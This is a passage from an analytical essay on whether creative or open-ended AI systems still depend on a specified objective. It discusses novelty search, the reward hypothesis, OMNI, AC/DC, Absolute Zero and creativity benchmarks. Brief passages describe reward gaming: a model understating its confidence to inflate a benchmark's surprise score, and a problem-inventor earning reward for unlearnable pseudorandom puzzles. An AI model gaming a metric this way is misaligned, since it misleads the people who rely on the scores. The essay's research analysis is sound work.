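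Hertzmann also argues that novelty search, when used to find a path, is essentially a variant of a standard planning method, the rapidly-exploring random tree. The planner builds a tree of positions that a robot can reach. It picks a random point, finds the nearest position in the tree, and adds a short branch towards the point. Most random points fall in large unexplored areas, so the tree spreads into them, much as novelty search spreads robots through a maze. The planner stops when a branch reaches the goal.

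The comparison is fair, but it supports both sides. Roboticists call this planner goal-directed, so novelty search with a goal check at the end seems to be goal-directed too. However, in the planner's simplest form, the goal doesn't affect where the tree grows. A system with a goal can evidently search well without using the goal to guide its search, which is most of what Lehman and Stanley wanted to show.

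### Solving problems or making things

Some researchers who build creative software reject the language of problems. In *Computational Creativity* (2012), Colton and Wiggins consider it inappropriate to describe composing a sonata as a problem to be solved, so they also reject techniques that amount to optimisation or classification. They prefer to speak of generating artefacts, and they see automating an activity as an opportunity to produce something of cultural value.

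In practice, the two approaches overlap. Colton and Wiggins give the example of the Painting Fool, a program that arranged hundreds of rectangles into city skylines. It first used an evolutionary algorithm with a handwritten fitness function, based on how the rectangles' size, shape, colour and position were related. The researchers then gave the ingredients of that function to HR, a program that invents mathematical concepts, and HR invented ten new fitness functions. One of them favoured having more buildings in the centre, and the algorithm satisfied it by placing buildings on top of each other, an idea that Colton and Wiggins call novel. Although HR invented this function, people chose its ingredients, and the evolutionary algorithm still optimised it. Colton and Wiggins add that researchers in this area are often more interested in the second-best tenth of the candidates than in the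 best tenth, which suggests that the fitness scores miss some of what people find interesting.

Colton and Wiggins return to the language of problems when they discuss progress. Software that chooses its own templates and standards may write worse poems than a simpler program whose author picks out the good ones, so the field would be going backwards if judged by the quality of the poems. They argue that the newer software is in effect "solving sets of more difficult problems". Their distinction is still useful as advice, because it discourages researchers from judging creative software by a single score. But it doesn't show that anyone can tell whether such software is improving without some measure of success.

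### The reply that everything has a task

A common reply to the critics is that their use of "task" is trivial, because any process can be described as maximising something. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can say that it maximises a function equal to 1 whenever it does what it in fact does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), describe an equivalent construction for reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets +1 for following a fixed rule of behaviour, whatever the rule is, and −1 for departing from it. If having a task means only this, creativity is a task, but so is any other behaviour.

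The reply works against the argument that creative processes must have objectives because all processes do. It works less well against the claim that novelty search has one. Nobody could write down the twitching creature's function without first knowing how it twitches, and nothing in the creature uses the function. Lehman and Stanley wrote the novelty formula before any robot had moved, and the computer uses it to decide which robots to copy, so a different formula would have produced different robots. If an objective must be written in advance and used by the process, novelty search and compression progress both have objectives, while a network that drifts at random has none.

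People are a harder case because nobody can look up their formula. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues propose that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it optimises for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards some cheese passes this test, unlike one that wanders at random. Researchers who don't know the goal can test a class of goals, such as everything the mouse might want to do with the cheese. But they have to keep the class narrow because, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, a utility function over complete histories can trivially describe any behaviour.

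In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that such a test can be objective. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse looks the same as one that is searching. It is also hard to tell whether a tennis player's goal is to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures only indicate how well a model fits the system it describes.

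This is a problem for Hertzmann's account of Elvis, since "record a good song" would fit almost any session that produced a record. The description does help to explain why a band keeps working on one song, as the Beatles did with "Get Back". But it is of little use for predicting what they will play next, and an engineer couldn't train a program on it.

### Two rankings on a line

We can work out exactly what is fixed and what changes in novelty search. Suppose a robot moves along a line. Its behaviour is the position where it stops, and its novelty is the mean distance from that position to the two nearest positions in the archive (k = 2). We can compare the novelty of positions 5 and −2 before and after the search adds 5 and 6 to its archive.

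| Archive | Novelty of 5 | Novelty of −2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 | (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 | −2 |

No fixed score for each position, s(x), can match both rows. The first row requires s(5) to be greater than s(−2), and the second requires it to be smaller. But we calculated both rows with the same function, ρ(x, A), where x is the position and A is the archive, which changed between the rows.

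*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent should divide its time equally between two rooms. If one room gives more reward than the other, the agent does best by staying there. If both give the same reward, every way of dividing its time is equally good, including never leaving the first room. So no fixed rewards make an equal split the only best choice. But a second algorithm can keep raising the reward for whichever room the agent has neglected. The paper shows that, for a broad class of goals, the average of the agent's successive strategies then approaches the goal. The rewards keep changing even though a person specified the goal only once, at the start.

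Defenders of novelty search can therefore claim that, unlike a search for the maze's exit, it has no fixed ranking of behaviours and no behaviour at which it is finished. Critics can claim that it still has a fixed rule for producing rankings, which somebody wrote and which may fail to capture what that person wanted. The example doesn't show that novelty search needs no specification, or that novelty is an objective just like distance to the exit, since a search that follows distance can get stuck where novelty search would move on.

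### Which goals a reward can express

The critics' argument would be stronger if every goal could be written as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed roughly this in his reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If that is right and creativity is a goal, then creativity can be written as a reward.

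Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
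- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four axioms are the standard ones for rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. They guarantee a utility function u that gives every history a value. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true, because we can define the reward for each new experience as the resulting change in u. But calculating this reward may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened, which no real agent has.

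The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five exactly when there is a reward r such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is whatever history follows the experience t.

A preference for novelty breaks the fifth axiom. Under the formula, if A is better than B, then A is still at least as good as B after any experience t, because the difference becomes γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)] and γ(t) is never negative. But on the line, stopping at 5 was better than stopping at −2 only until the search had visited 5 and 6, and then it was worse. A reward that depends only on where the latest robot stopped cannot represent this reversal.

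Adding memory solves the problem, because a program that receives the whole archive along with each new position can calculate novelty from its latest observation. Bowling and colleagues note that redefining the agent's state resolves a similar case, in which the goal is to act differently in two situations. A reward can therefore express novelty, but only if somebody decides what the agent should remember.

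#### What the axioms rule out

Memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while staying within an energy budget on average. Plan A earns 1 and exactly meets the budget. Plan B earns 2 but exceeds the budget by 1, so the company prefers A. Now suppose that on half of all days, chosen by a coin toss, the taxi runs an errand that earns nothing and saves 1 unit of energy. Combined with the errand, plan A earns 0.5 on average and plan B earns 1. Plan B now meets the budget too, so the company prefers it. Independence forbids this reversal, even though the company's goal seems perfectly sensible. (This is a simplified version of an example from Bowling and colleagues.)

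Completeness is more of a problem for creativity. Abel and colleagues point out that values such as happiness and justice may be impossible to compare, and that it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Someone might likewise think that a great sonata and a great proof can't be compared. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the sonata if it became slightly better, while someone who thinks the two can't be compared might still have no preference. A single reward can't express that attitude. Abel and colleagues advise researchers to remember what they give up when they write a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

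The theorem also starts from preferences that somebody already has. It proves that a suitable reward exists, and Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for constructing it from the preferences. But the preferences have to cover every possible history, including those that contain paintings and theories nobody has imagined. Deutsch could accept the theorem and still say that nobody can supply these preferences in advance. The reward hypothesis therefore gives the critics less support than they might hope for, because engineers may have no way to find a reward for creativity even if one exists.

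### What the designer still chooses

A designer who wants a program to explore still has to choose a measure of exploration, and the choice can matter a great deal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent has to choose between two permanent modes. Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display on, showing a random colour and a digit that the agent sets by pressing one of two buttons. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

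The agent can learn nothing from the display, because it already knows the rule that generates the digits and colours. An agent that chose inspection could use that rule to simulate the display, but one that chose play can't learn by waiting what inspection would have revealed, because a silent alarm may always ring later. Inspection is therefore the more informative choice. But when Viteri and colleagues calculated the best strategy for several common rewards, they found that rewarding rare observations (over 64 or more steps), surprise, or the agent's influence over what it sees all favoured play. They also constructed a score that always favours the more informative strategy, and proved that total information gain does too when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent considers each of them possible. These results concern ideal strategies, not trained programs, but they show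 that "explore" is too vague an instruction to determine what a program should do, even in a very simple world.

#### Choosing the behaviour space

In novelty search, the designer also chooses the behaviour space. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) regard novelty search as a family of methods, one for each way of describing behaviour. What the search explores, how diverse its results are and how well they perform all depend on the designer's beliefs about which features matter. Raisbeck and colleagues quote Lehman and Stanley's own advice that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain", and object that following it makes it almost impossible to separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's.

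Supporters of the method acknowledge this choice. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) describes the method as defining a behaviour space "in which diversity is interesting" and then searching for networks that behave differently in it. The designer therefore has to judge what is interesting before the search starts, much as someone setting Looks's weights has to judge which data is worth compressing.

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) lists the descriptions that earlier researchers had used. For a robot collecting balls, they recorded where the balls ended up. For simulated creatures, they recorded height, mass and number of joints. For a robot that had to seek out lights, they recorded which of seven light switches it had activated. If a designer records only the switches, the robot's behaviour can count as new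 only when it activates a new combination of them, even though the designer never told it to activate them.

A poor description of behaviour can ruin the search, as Lehman and Stanley found when they described robots only by their distance from the goal. Too much detail can also hurt the search. Gomes and colleagues cite several studies in which novelty search did badly because the behaviour space was vast or included features unrelated to the task. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) explains that evolution may concentrate on parts of the space that don't matter. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of the method and reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

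Another reason is geometrical. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and furthest neighbours of a point often become almost equally far away. For two random points in a square with sides of length 1, the average distance is about 0.52 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. In a 400-dimensional cube with the same side length, the average is about 8.2 but the standard deviation is still only about 0.24. Nearly all pairs are therefore about equally far apart, and the novelty score barely differs between candidates.

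The lists of 400 numbers in Lehman and Stanley's maze didn't cause this problem, but those numbers were far from random. They traced a robot's route, so each position had to be close to the one before. The number of features seems to matter less than whether real behaviour varies independently along them.

#### Letting the program find the space

Researchers have tried to take this choice away from the designer. One way is to use a description general enough for any problem, such as the actions a robot would take in a fixed set of situations. Raisbeck and colleagues note that somebody still has to choose the situations and decide how much each one counts. Such a description can also treat two robots as different because of how they would act in a situation that neither ever encounters.

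Gomes and colleagues automate part of the work. The designer lists the objects in the simulation and their properties, such as each robot's position and speed, and a program calculates features from them, including the average distance between groups. They tested the method on three problems: robots sharing a charging station, robots escaping through a gate that closes soon after the first one passes, and three predators chasing one prey. The automatic descriptions led to solutions about as good as those from descriptions designed for each problem. However, one version of the method gives more weight to features related to the fitness score, so the goal affects how much each difference counts.

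*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) presents STAX, a system that learns the behaviour space during the search with an autoencoder, which turns each observation into a short code. STAX looks for candidates whose codes differ from earlier ones, and when it finds a reward, it starts a local search to improve on it. In three simulated environments with rare rewards, it performed about as well as existing methods while needing much less prior information about the task. Paolo and colleagues also cite work by Hagg and colleagues in which learned spaces produced more diverse solutions than spaces designed by hand.

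This is good evidence that a designer doesn't have to know which features matter. But the autoencoder has its own objective, to rebuild observations accurately, and the features that help it do so aren't always the interesting ones. If it learns from camera images, a large moving shadow may affect the code more than a small object in the robot's hand. STAX also favours candidates whose observations the autoencoder rebuilds badly, on the assumption that similar observations were rare in its training data. A television showing static would keep that error high indefinitely, so somebody would still have to keep it out of the camera's view.

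## Does the task disappear when a model sets its own tasks?

STAX learns which features of behaviour to compare, but people still choose the rewards it looks for. In some newer systems, a language model invents the problems, so nobody has to list the tasks. To find out whether the task has disappeared or is just specified elsewhere, we can check what decides in each system whether a problem is worth solving and whether an answer is right.

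### New and learnable, but to whom?

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and worth learning from. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make this idea precise. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as pictures, proofs or strategies for Go, and an observer tries to predict later artefacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected loss in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

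- Novelty: there is always a harder artefact to come. For every t and every T > t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more artefacts always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The simplest loss that meets both conditions is T − t:

| Artefacts seen | Loss on the 4th | Loss on the 5th | Loss on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

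Novelty means that the loss increases along each row, and learnability means that it decreases down each column. A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned that the picture is random, all later frames are equally hard to predict. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

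Hughes and colleagues leave interest out of the definition and treat the interesting features of an artefact as whichever ones the observer's loss measures. They call the choice of observer "a free parameter of great importance". A machine might compose a piano piece every day, always in C major and two minutes long. An observer who predicts only the key and the length has nothing left to learn after a few days, while one who predicts the notes may keep learning for years. The machine is therefore open-ended only for the second observer.

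Whether a series is open-ended also depends on the observer's abilities. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will find the series open-ended only until they start forgetting the earlier ones, since a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle to follow an article on the chain rule.

Under this definition, a system can be open-ended and still have a fixed task. Hughes and colleagues cite AlphaGo as an open-ended system because its strategies kept surprising expert players, who could still learn from them. But its objective was always to win at Go.

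Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artefacts, invent new, learnable ones, and credit the system with them. This requirement seems to conflict with Deutsch's view that nobody can say beforehand what creative work will achieve, though they cite him on how knowledge grows. Deutsch could reply that the observer only watches. The conflict becomes real if engineers use the definition to search for open-ended systems, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, because the observer's loss is then part of the search criterion.

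### A language model as the judge

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2023) leave the choice of tasks to a language model. A learner in a rich world can practise infinitely many things. Picking tasks on which it is making progress rules out the impossible ones and those it has mastered, but a household robot could still spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly different ways. They doubt that any formula for interestingness would help, because earlier formulas led to output that fitted the formula without being interesting. They use a language model instead because it has been trained on a great deal of what people write about things that interest or bore them.

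OMNI first gives each task a weight based on how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then gives a language model a description of the world, a list of what the agent already does well, and some examples of how to choose. The model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring one by 0.001. If the agent were progressing equally fast on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, correct labels would raise the share of practice it spends on the interesting tasks from 14% to 99.4%.

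The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, with GPT-3 as the judge. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 1,023 that the agent could never complete and 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time. The table shows medians over ten runs.

| How OMNI or its rivals chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Success on interesting tasks |
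|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The judge helped the agent learn even the boring tasks that the judge rejected. At least 67 of the 82 tasks the agent learned must have been boring, which is more than the total number of tasks learned by the agent without a judge.

But people had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting. The researchers used the 15 tasks in the original game that had nothing to do with survival as the interesting ones, and made boring versions by adding numbers to them. The agent did about equally well when they replaced GPT-3 with an oracle they had built to identify the interesting tasks. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could reproduce a distinction its users had already made, which is useful, but it couldn't show whether GPT-3 would recognise something interesting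 that nobody had thought of.

In a second experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed its own tasks instead of using a list, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code to check whether the agent had done them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when a program generated tasks at random and the agent chose among them by learning progress. Zhang and colleagues scored each method only on tasks it had sampled, so some of the advantage comes from GPT-4 proposing easier or more sensible tasks.

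A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has language models write the code for the surroundings as well as the task. The archive soon becomes too large for a model to read at once, so a judge compares each new task with the most similar old ones and decides whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024), the researchers started with a few examples, such as kicking a ball through posts and crossing a bridge. By the time they stopped the system to save computing costs, it had invented more than 200 tasks, including clearing dishes from tables in a crowded restaurant.

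#### Whose taste is it?

In these systems, the judge's prompt and the human writing it was trained on specify the objective. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that such a judge in effect selects what a person would want to learn next. A machine that learns differently and has different knowledge might benefit from something else, and the judge can't identify which patterns that machine is close to discovering. They accept that OMNI works in practice, but doubt that it could distinguish promising ideas from unpromising ones in subjects people haven't explored.

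The computer scientist Jakob Foerster told Science News that these systems aren't truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius, also a computer scientist, called language models "super normie" but thought this might be an advantage, since it could lead them to choose things that are "novel but not too novel". Jeff Clune, who leads the laboratory behind both systems, hopes that a growing library of stepping stones could eventually take such a system beyond human ways of thinking.

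The judge does import human taste, as the objection says, but for many purposes that is what people want. Someone who hopes for useful inventions has little reason to prefer a judge with nonhuman taste. The objection is much stronger against the claim that OMNI works without a specification, which Zhang and colleagues don't make. They expect any judge to develop faults once a system is trained to score well with it, and suggest correcting it with more human ratings. People would then specify what is interesting by giving examples, much as they do when they train a reward model on human judgements.

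### Evolving tasks and models together

OMNI trains agents but leaves the language model alone. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolve language models along with the tasks that test them. Their system, AC/DC, starts with at least three models that developers have adapted from the same base model, typically one for mathematics, one for programming and one for general use. It then works as follows:

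1. It merges pairs of models by mixing their differences from the base model. If a weight is 10 in the base model and 12 and 16 in the parents, an equal mix gives the offspring 14. The system also adds some random noise.
2. It tests the offspring on up to 250 tasks, and a judge model rejects any that write gibberish.
3. It keeps the model with the highest score, along with others that can solve tasks which higher-scoring models fail.
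4. Every five generations, a larger language model, the "scientist", writes new tasks based on old ones. It makes a task harder if the current models find it too easy and easier if they find it too hard. Otherwise it writes something new.
5. A judge compares each new task with the three most similar earlier ones. The scientist tries to solve its own task and corrects mistakes in the code, and the system discards tasks that no model can solve.

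In step 5, the judge model decides whether a task is "interestingly new". Its instructions are to consider how new the subject is, how difficult the task is, which abilities the task measures, whether the model being tested succeeded, and any other factors that may matter. The instructions don't specify how new is new enough, or whether a new subject matters more than a harder problem, so most of the decision depends on what the judge model learned in training.

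AC/DC still has tasks in Mitchell's sense. For each problem, the scientist has to supply a Python function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so every invented task has its own performance measure P. The scientist can also misspecify a task by writing a measure that doesn't capture what the question asks. One published example contains two questions, about the chemistry of water and its role in photosynthesis. The scientist's scoring function applies the criteria for both questions to each answer, so a perfect answer to the chemistry question could fail for not mentioning photosynthesis.

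Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that such a population only decentralises the problem of deciding what is interesting. We can think of all the models and tasks as one large learner, which still has to estimate where it is likely to make progress.

#### What the system achieved

Dai and colleagues ran AC/DC for 50 generations, chose a small team of the resulting models, and tested it on public benchmarks not used in the evolution. Their main measure was coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the team answered correctly. Averaged over four model families, a team of eight covered 2 percentage points more than a general-purpose model of the same size that answered eight times. The team covered 10 points more than a much larger model, but that model answered only once.

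High coverage is useful only if somebody can tell which of the eight answers is right. When another model had to pick one, the average advantage over the larger model disappeared. A simpler method, which put each question to the three starting models eight times in total, had slightly higher coverage than AC/DC in three of the four families, though considerably lower coverage in the fourth. Dai and colleagues object, fairly, that a person has to decide how to divide the eight attempts among the models, but that is a much smaller job than designing AC/DC.

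The invented tasks are better evidence of creativity. Three expert reviewers rated 47 of them alongside 49 questions from standard benchmarks:

| Reviewers' rating | Invented tasks | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike standard benchmarks | 69% | 10% |
| Creative | 38% | 6% |

The reviewers also found 98% of the invented tasks correct but considered most of them uncreative, even though the tasks had passed a judge's check for interesting novelty.

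Settings that look purely technical specify part of the objective. During evolution, AC/DC cut answers off at 512 tokens, which favoured models that wrote concisely, though nobody had set conciseness as a goal. This helped them on a physics question in a benchmark with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which most rival answers exceeded. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that a scientist that never changes restricts what the system can explore, and that merging mostly recombines abilities the starting models already have.

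### Problems that a computer can check

A judge's taste matters less if the system can verify its answers mechanically. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Absolute Zero*, where one language model both invents programming problems and solves them. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber, who earlier proposed pairing a learner that invents questions with one that answers them.

Every problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, the program might reverse a list, turning 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. The model then has to work out one part from the others:

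- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it gets a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that also works for pairs it hasn't seen.

The computer runs each proposed program to find the correct output. It rejects a program that crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Training can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

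The model earns 1 for solving a problem. For inventing one, it earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed. (It loses points for wrong answers and incorrect formatting.) With eight attempts, the rewards for inventing a problem are:

| Successful attempts | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty the most.

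The formula also measures how often the model succeeds now, not how much it would learn by practising. A program could run a pseudorandom number generator for a thousand steps and report whether the last number is odd or even. It passes all the checks because it gives the same output every time. A solver that can't carry out the whole calculation has to guess and is right about half the time, so the reward for inventing this problem is about 0.5. The model would get the same reward for a problem it was halfway to mastering, though it can learn almost nothing from this one. The trick resembles the revealed key that defeats compression progress, and a checker that only runs programs can't detect it.

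Even so, the method raised the scores of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. The model's combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The gain in mathematics is especially impressive because the method trained the model only on programs. However, three of the four competing models trained on collections of mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics.

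Zhao and colleagues describe this as training with "zero data", which is true of the stage they added. The model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. That earlier learning mattered, since the model specialized for code started out worse at mathematics than the general model but ended slightly better. The researchers also chose Python as the checker, wrote the reward and chose the three kinds of problem. People no longer write the individual problems, but they still decide what counts as a problem and what counts as an answer.

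### Rewarding creativity directly

Developers can train a model to write more creatively instead of having it invent problems. They often use preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response in each pair more likely. The method doesn't define creativity, so whether the writing becomes more creative depends on how the developers choose the pairs.

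Diverse Preference Optimization trains a model towards the most unusual of its good responses and away from the most ordinary of its bad ones. If a model writes ten stories and all but one of the good ones are about lighthouse keepers, it learns from the good one that isn't. Developers therefore need one measure of what is good and another of what is unusual. Creative Preference Optimization adds scores for traits such as novelty and surprise to the usual preference for quality. It uses people's answers to psychologists' creativity tests and human ratings of those answers.

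An outside test suggests that the second method can do serious damage. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making language models more creative. It measures quality with a reward model and novelty as the share of four-word sequences that don't appear in the Pile, a large collection of text. The table shows some of the results, with the product of average quality and average novelty added in the last column.

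| Method | Quality | Novelty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely words | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.21 |
| Unchanged model | 0.506 | 0.447 | 0.23 |
| Prompts for "convergent-divergent thinking" | 0.481 | 0.517 | 0.25 |
| Doubled temperature, which makes unlikely words more common | 0.222 | 0.610 | 0.14 |
| Creative Preference Optimization | 0.097 | 0.560 | 0.05 |

Creative Preference Optimization made the writing 25% more novel but reduced its quality by 81%. Doubling the temperature, which requires no training, increased novelty more and reduced quality less. This is only one test, on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and reward models can be biased by length and style, but a loss this large is hard to explain by bias alone. The result also shows that what Kant called original nonsense can easily score well on a novelty measure, because jumbled words rarely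 appear in the Pile.

The table also shows that the choice of formula can change which method ranks best. Wang and colleagues define the creativity of a response as novelty times quality. The special prompts score highest on the product of average novelty and average quality, which only approximates that definition, while min-p sampling scores slightly below the unchanged model. But Wang and colleagues recommend measuring average quality on the most unusual quarter of a benchmark instead. Min-p sampling was the only method in the comparison that improved on the unchanged model by that measure, and the special prompts lowered the score.

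#### What creativity benchmarks measure

Benchmarks of creativity require the same kinds of choice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, score language models for usefulness, originality and surprise, then average the three. For stories and other open-ended work, another language model gives the scores, following a written rubric. For questions with a right answer, the scores come from formulas:

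- Usefulness is the share of the model's answers that are correct.
- Originality depends on how many clearly different correct answers it gives.
- Surprise is 1 minus the model's average stated confidence in its correct answers.

The last formula would be easy to exploit in training. On question answering, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86.6 for usefulness, 8.1 for originality and 17.1 for surprise. Its average was 37.3, and no other text model in the study had a higher one. If it had given the same answers but reported no confidence in them, its surprise score would have been 100 and its average 64.9. A model trained to do well on this benchmark could learn to understate its confidence instead of becoming more creative.

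Different measures have also led researchers to opposite conclusions. In a review of 82 papers, Wang and colleagues found that studies comparing models' writing with text from the web report more novelty in larger models, while studies comparing a model's responses with each other report less diversity. Both findings can be true, because a large model may write something that no person has written and then write nearly the same thing for everyone who asks.

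To look for something the benchmarks share, Wang and colleagues ranked 26 models separately on ordinary and unusual prompts from the same benchmark. They compared each ranking with people's votes on creative writing, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On one writing benchmark, the correlation was 0.33 to 0.39 for the two most unusual fifths of the prompts, but 0.06 to 0.15 for the rest. Doing well on unusual prompts therefore seems related to what people mean by creativity. It may also be related to general ability, because the models that win votes for creative writing are largely the ones that win votes for everything else.

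Choosing the Pile here is much like choosing the observer in the definition of open-endedness. A sentence that is new to the general public may be familiar to chemists, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a benchmark for scientists might compare responses with the research literature in their field instead of the Pile.

### An experiment that could settle the question

If the specification has moved into a judge, a checker or a collection of data, changing that part should change what the system achieves. Researchers have removed some parts to see how much they contribute. The scores below use different scales, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

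| System | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI in Crafter, interesting tasks learned | No judge of interestingness | 14 | 9 |
| AC/DC, team of eight | No judge of novelty | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| AC/DC, team of eight | No evolutionary components | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Absolute Zero, general 7B model | No training in inventing problems | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Absolute Zero, general 7B model | Deduction problems only | 46.8 | 43.3 |

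In Absolute Zero, the kinds of problem that people had chosen mattered more than teaching the model to invent good examples of them. AC/DC, by contrast, hardly needed its judge of novelty. This gives limited support to the view that taste doesn't have to be specified. Even without that judge, AC/DC still had a scientist instructed to be creative and to make its tasks different from earlier ones, so much the same taste was specified in another part of the system.

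A more decisive experiment would change all of these parts together. Researchers could run the same system with several judges trained on very different data, such as one trained mainly on mathematics and another mainly on fiction. They could also replace the Python checker with a physics simulator or a proof checker, start from different models, and then remove each part in turn. People who had no role in the design would rate the results without knowing which version produced them.

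If the mathematical judge led to good theorems and the literary one to good stories, or if the system produced nothing of value without them, the judges would be specifying the objective. But if people kept finding valuable results whichever judge was in place, and even without one, it would be hard to argue that the judge had specified those results. The checker would be the hardest part to remove, because without Python, Absolute Zero could not reward either the solver or the inventor of a problem.

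The people rating the results would have standards too, so every version of this experiment would involve judgements of value. But they could make those judgements after seeing the work, and the system would never have trained on them. Critics could still point to an objective somewhere in the code, but they would find it harder to argue that somebody has to say what is valuable before a machine can produce it.

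## Does the training objective determine what a network learns?

Critics of taskless learning can usually find an objective somewhere in a system's code, but finding one doesn't show how much of what the system learns is determined by it. The insurer's program had only one adjustable number, so squared error was enough to fix its answer at 3. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers, and its objective may determine what it outputs on the training data without determining how it computes those outputs. How it computes them starts to matter when someone gives the network unfamiliar data or trains it further.

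### Three networks with the same answers

The difference appears even in networks small enough to write on one line. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function y = |x|, which gives the size of a number without its sign. All three networks below compute it. (The expression max(0, x) means x or 0, whichever is larger.)

| Network | Starting weights | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = −1 after retraining |
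|---|---|---|---|
| k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)] | k = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x) | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c × x + d × max(0, −x) | c = 1, d = 2 | 1 | 0 |

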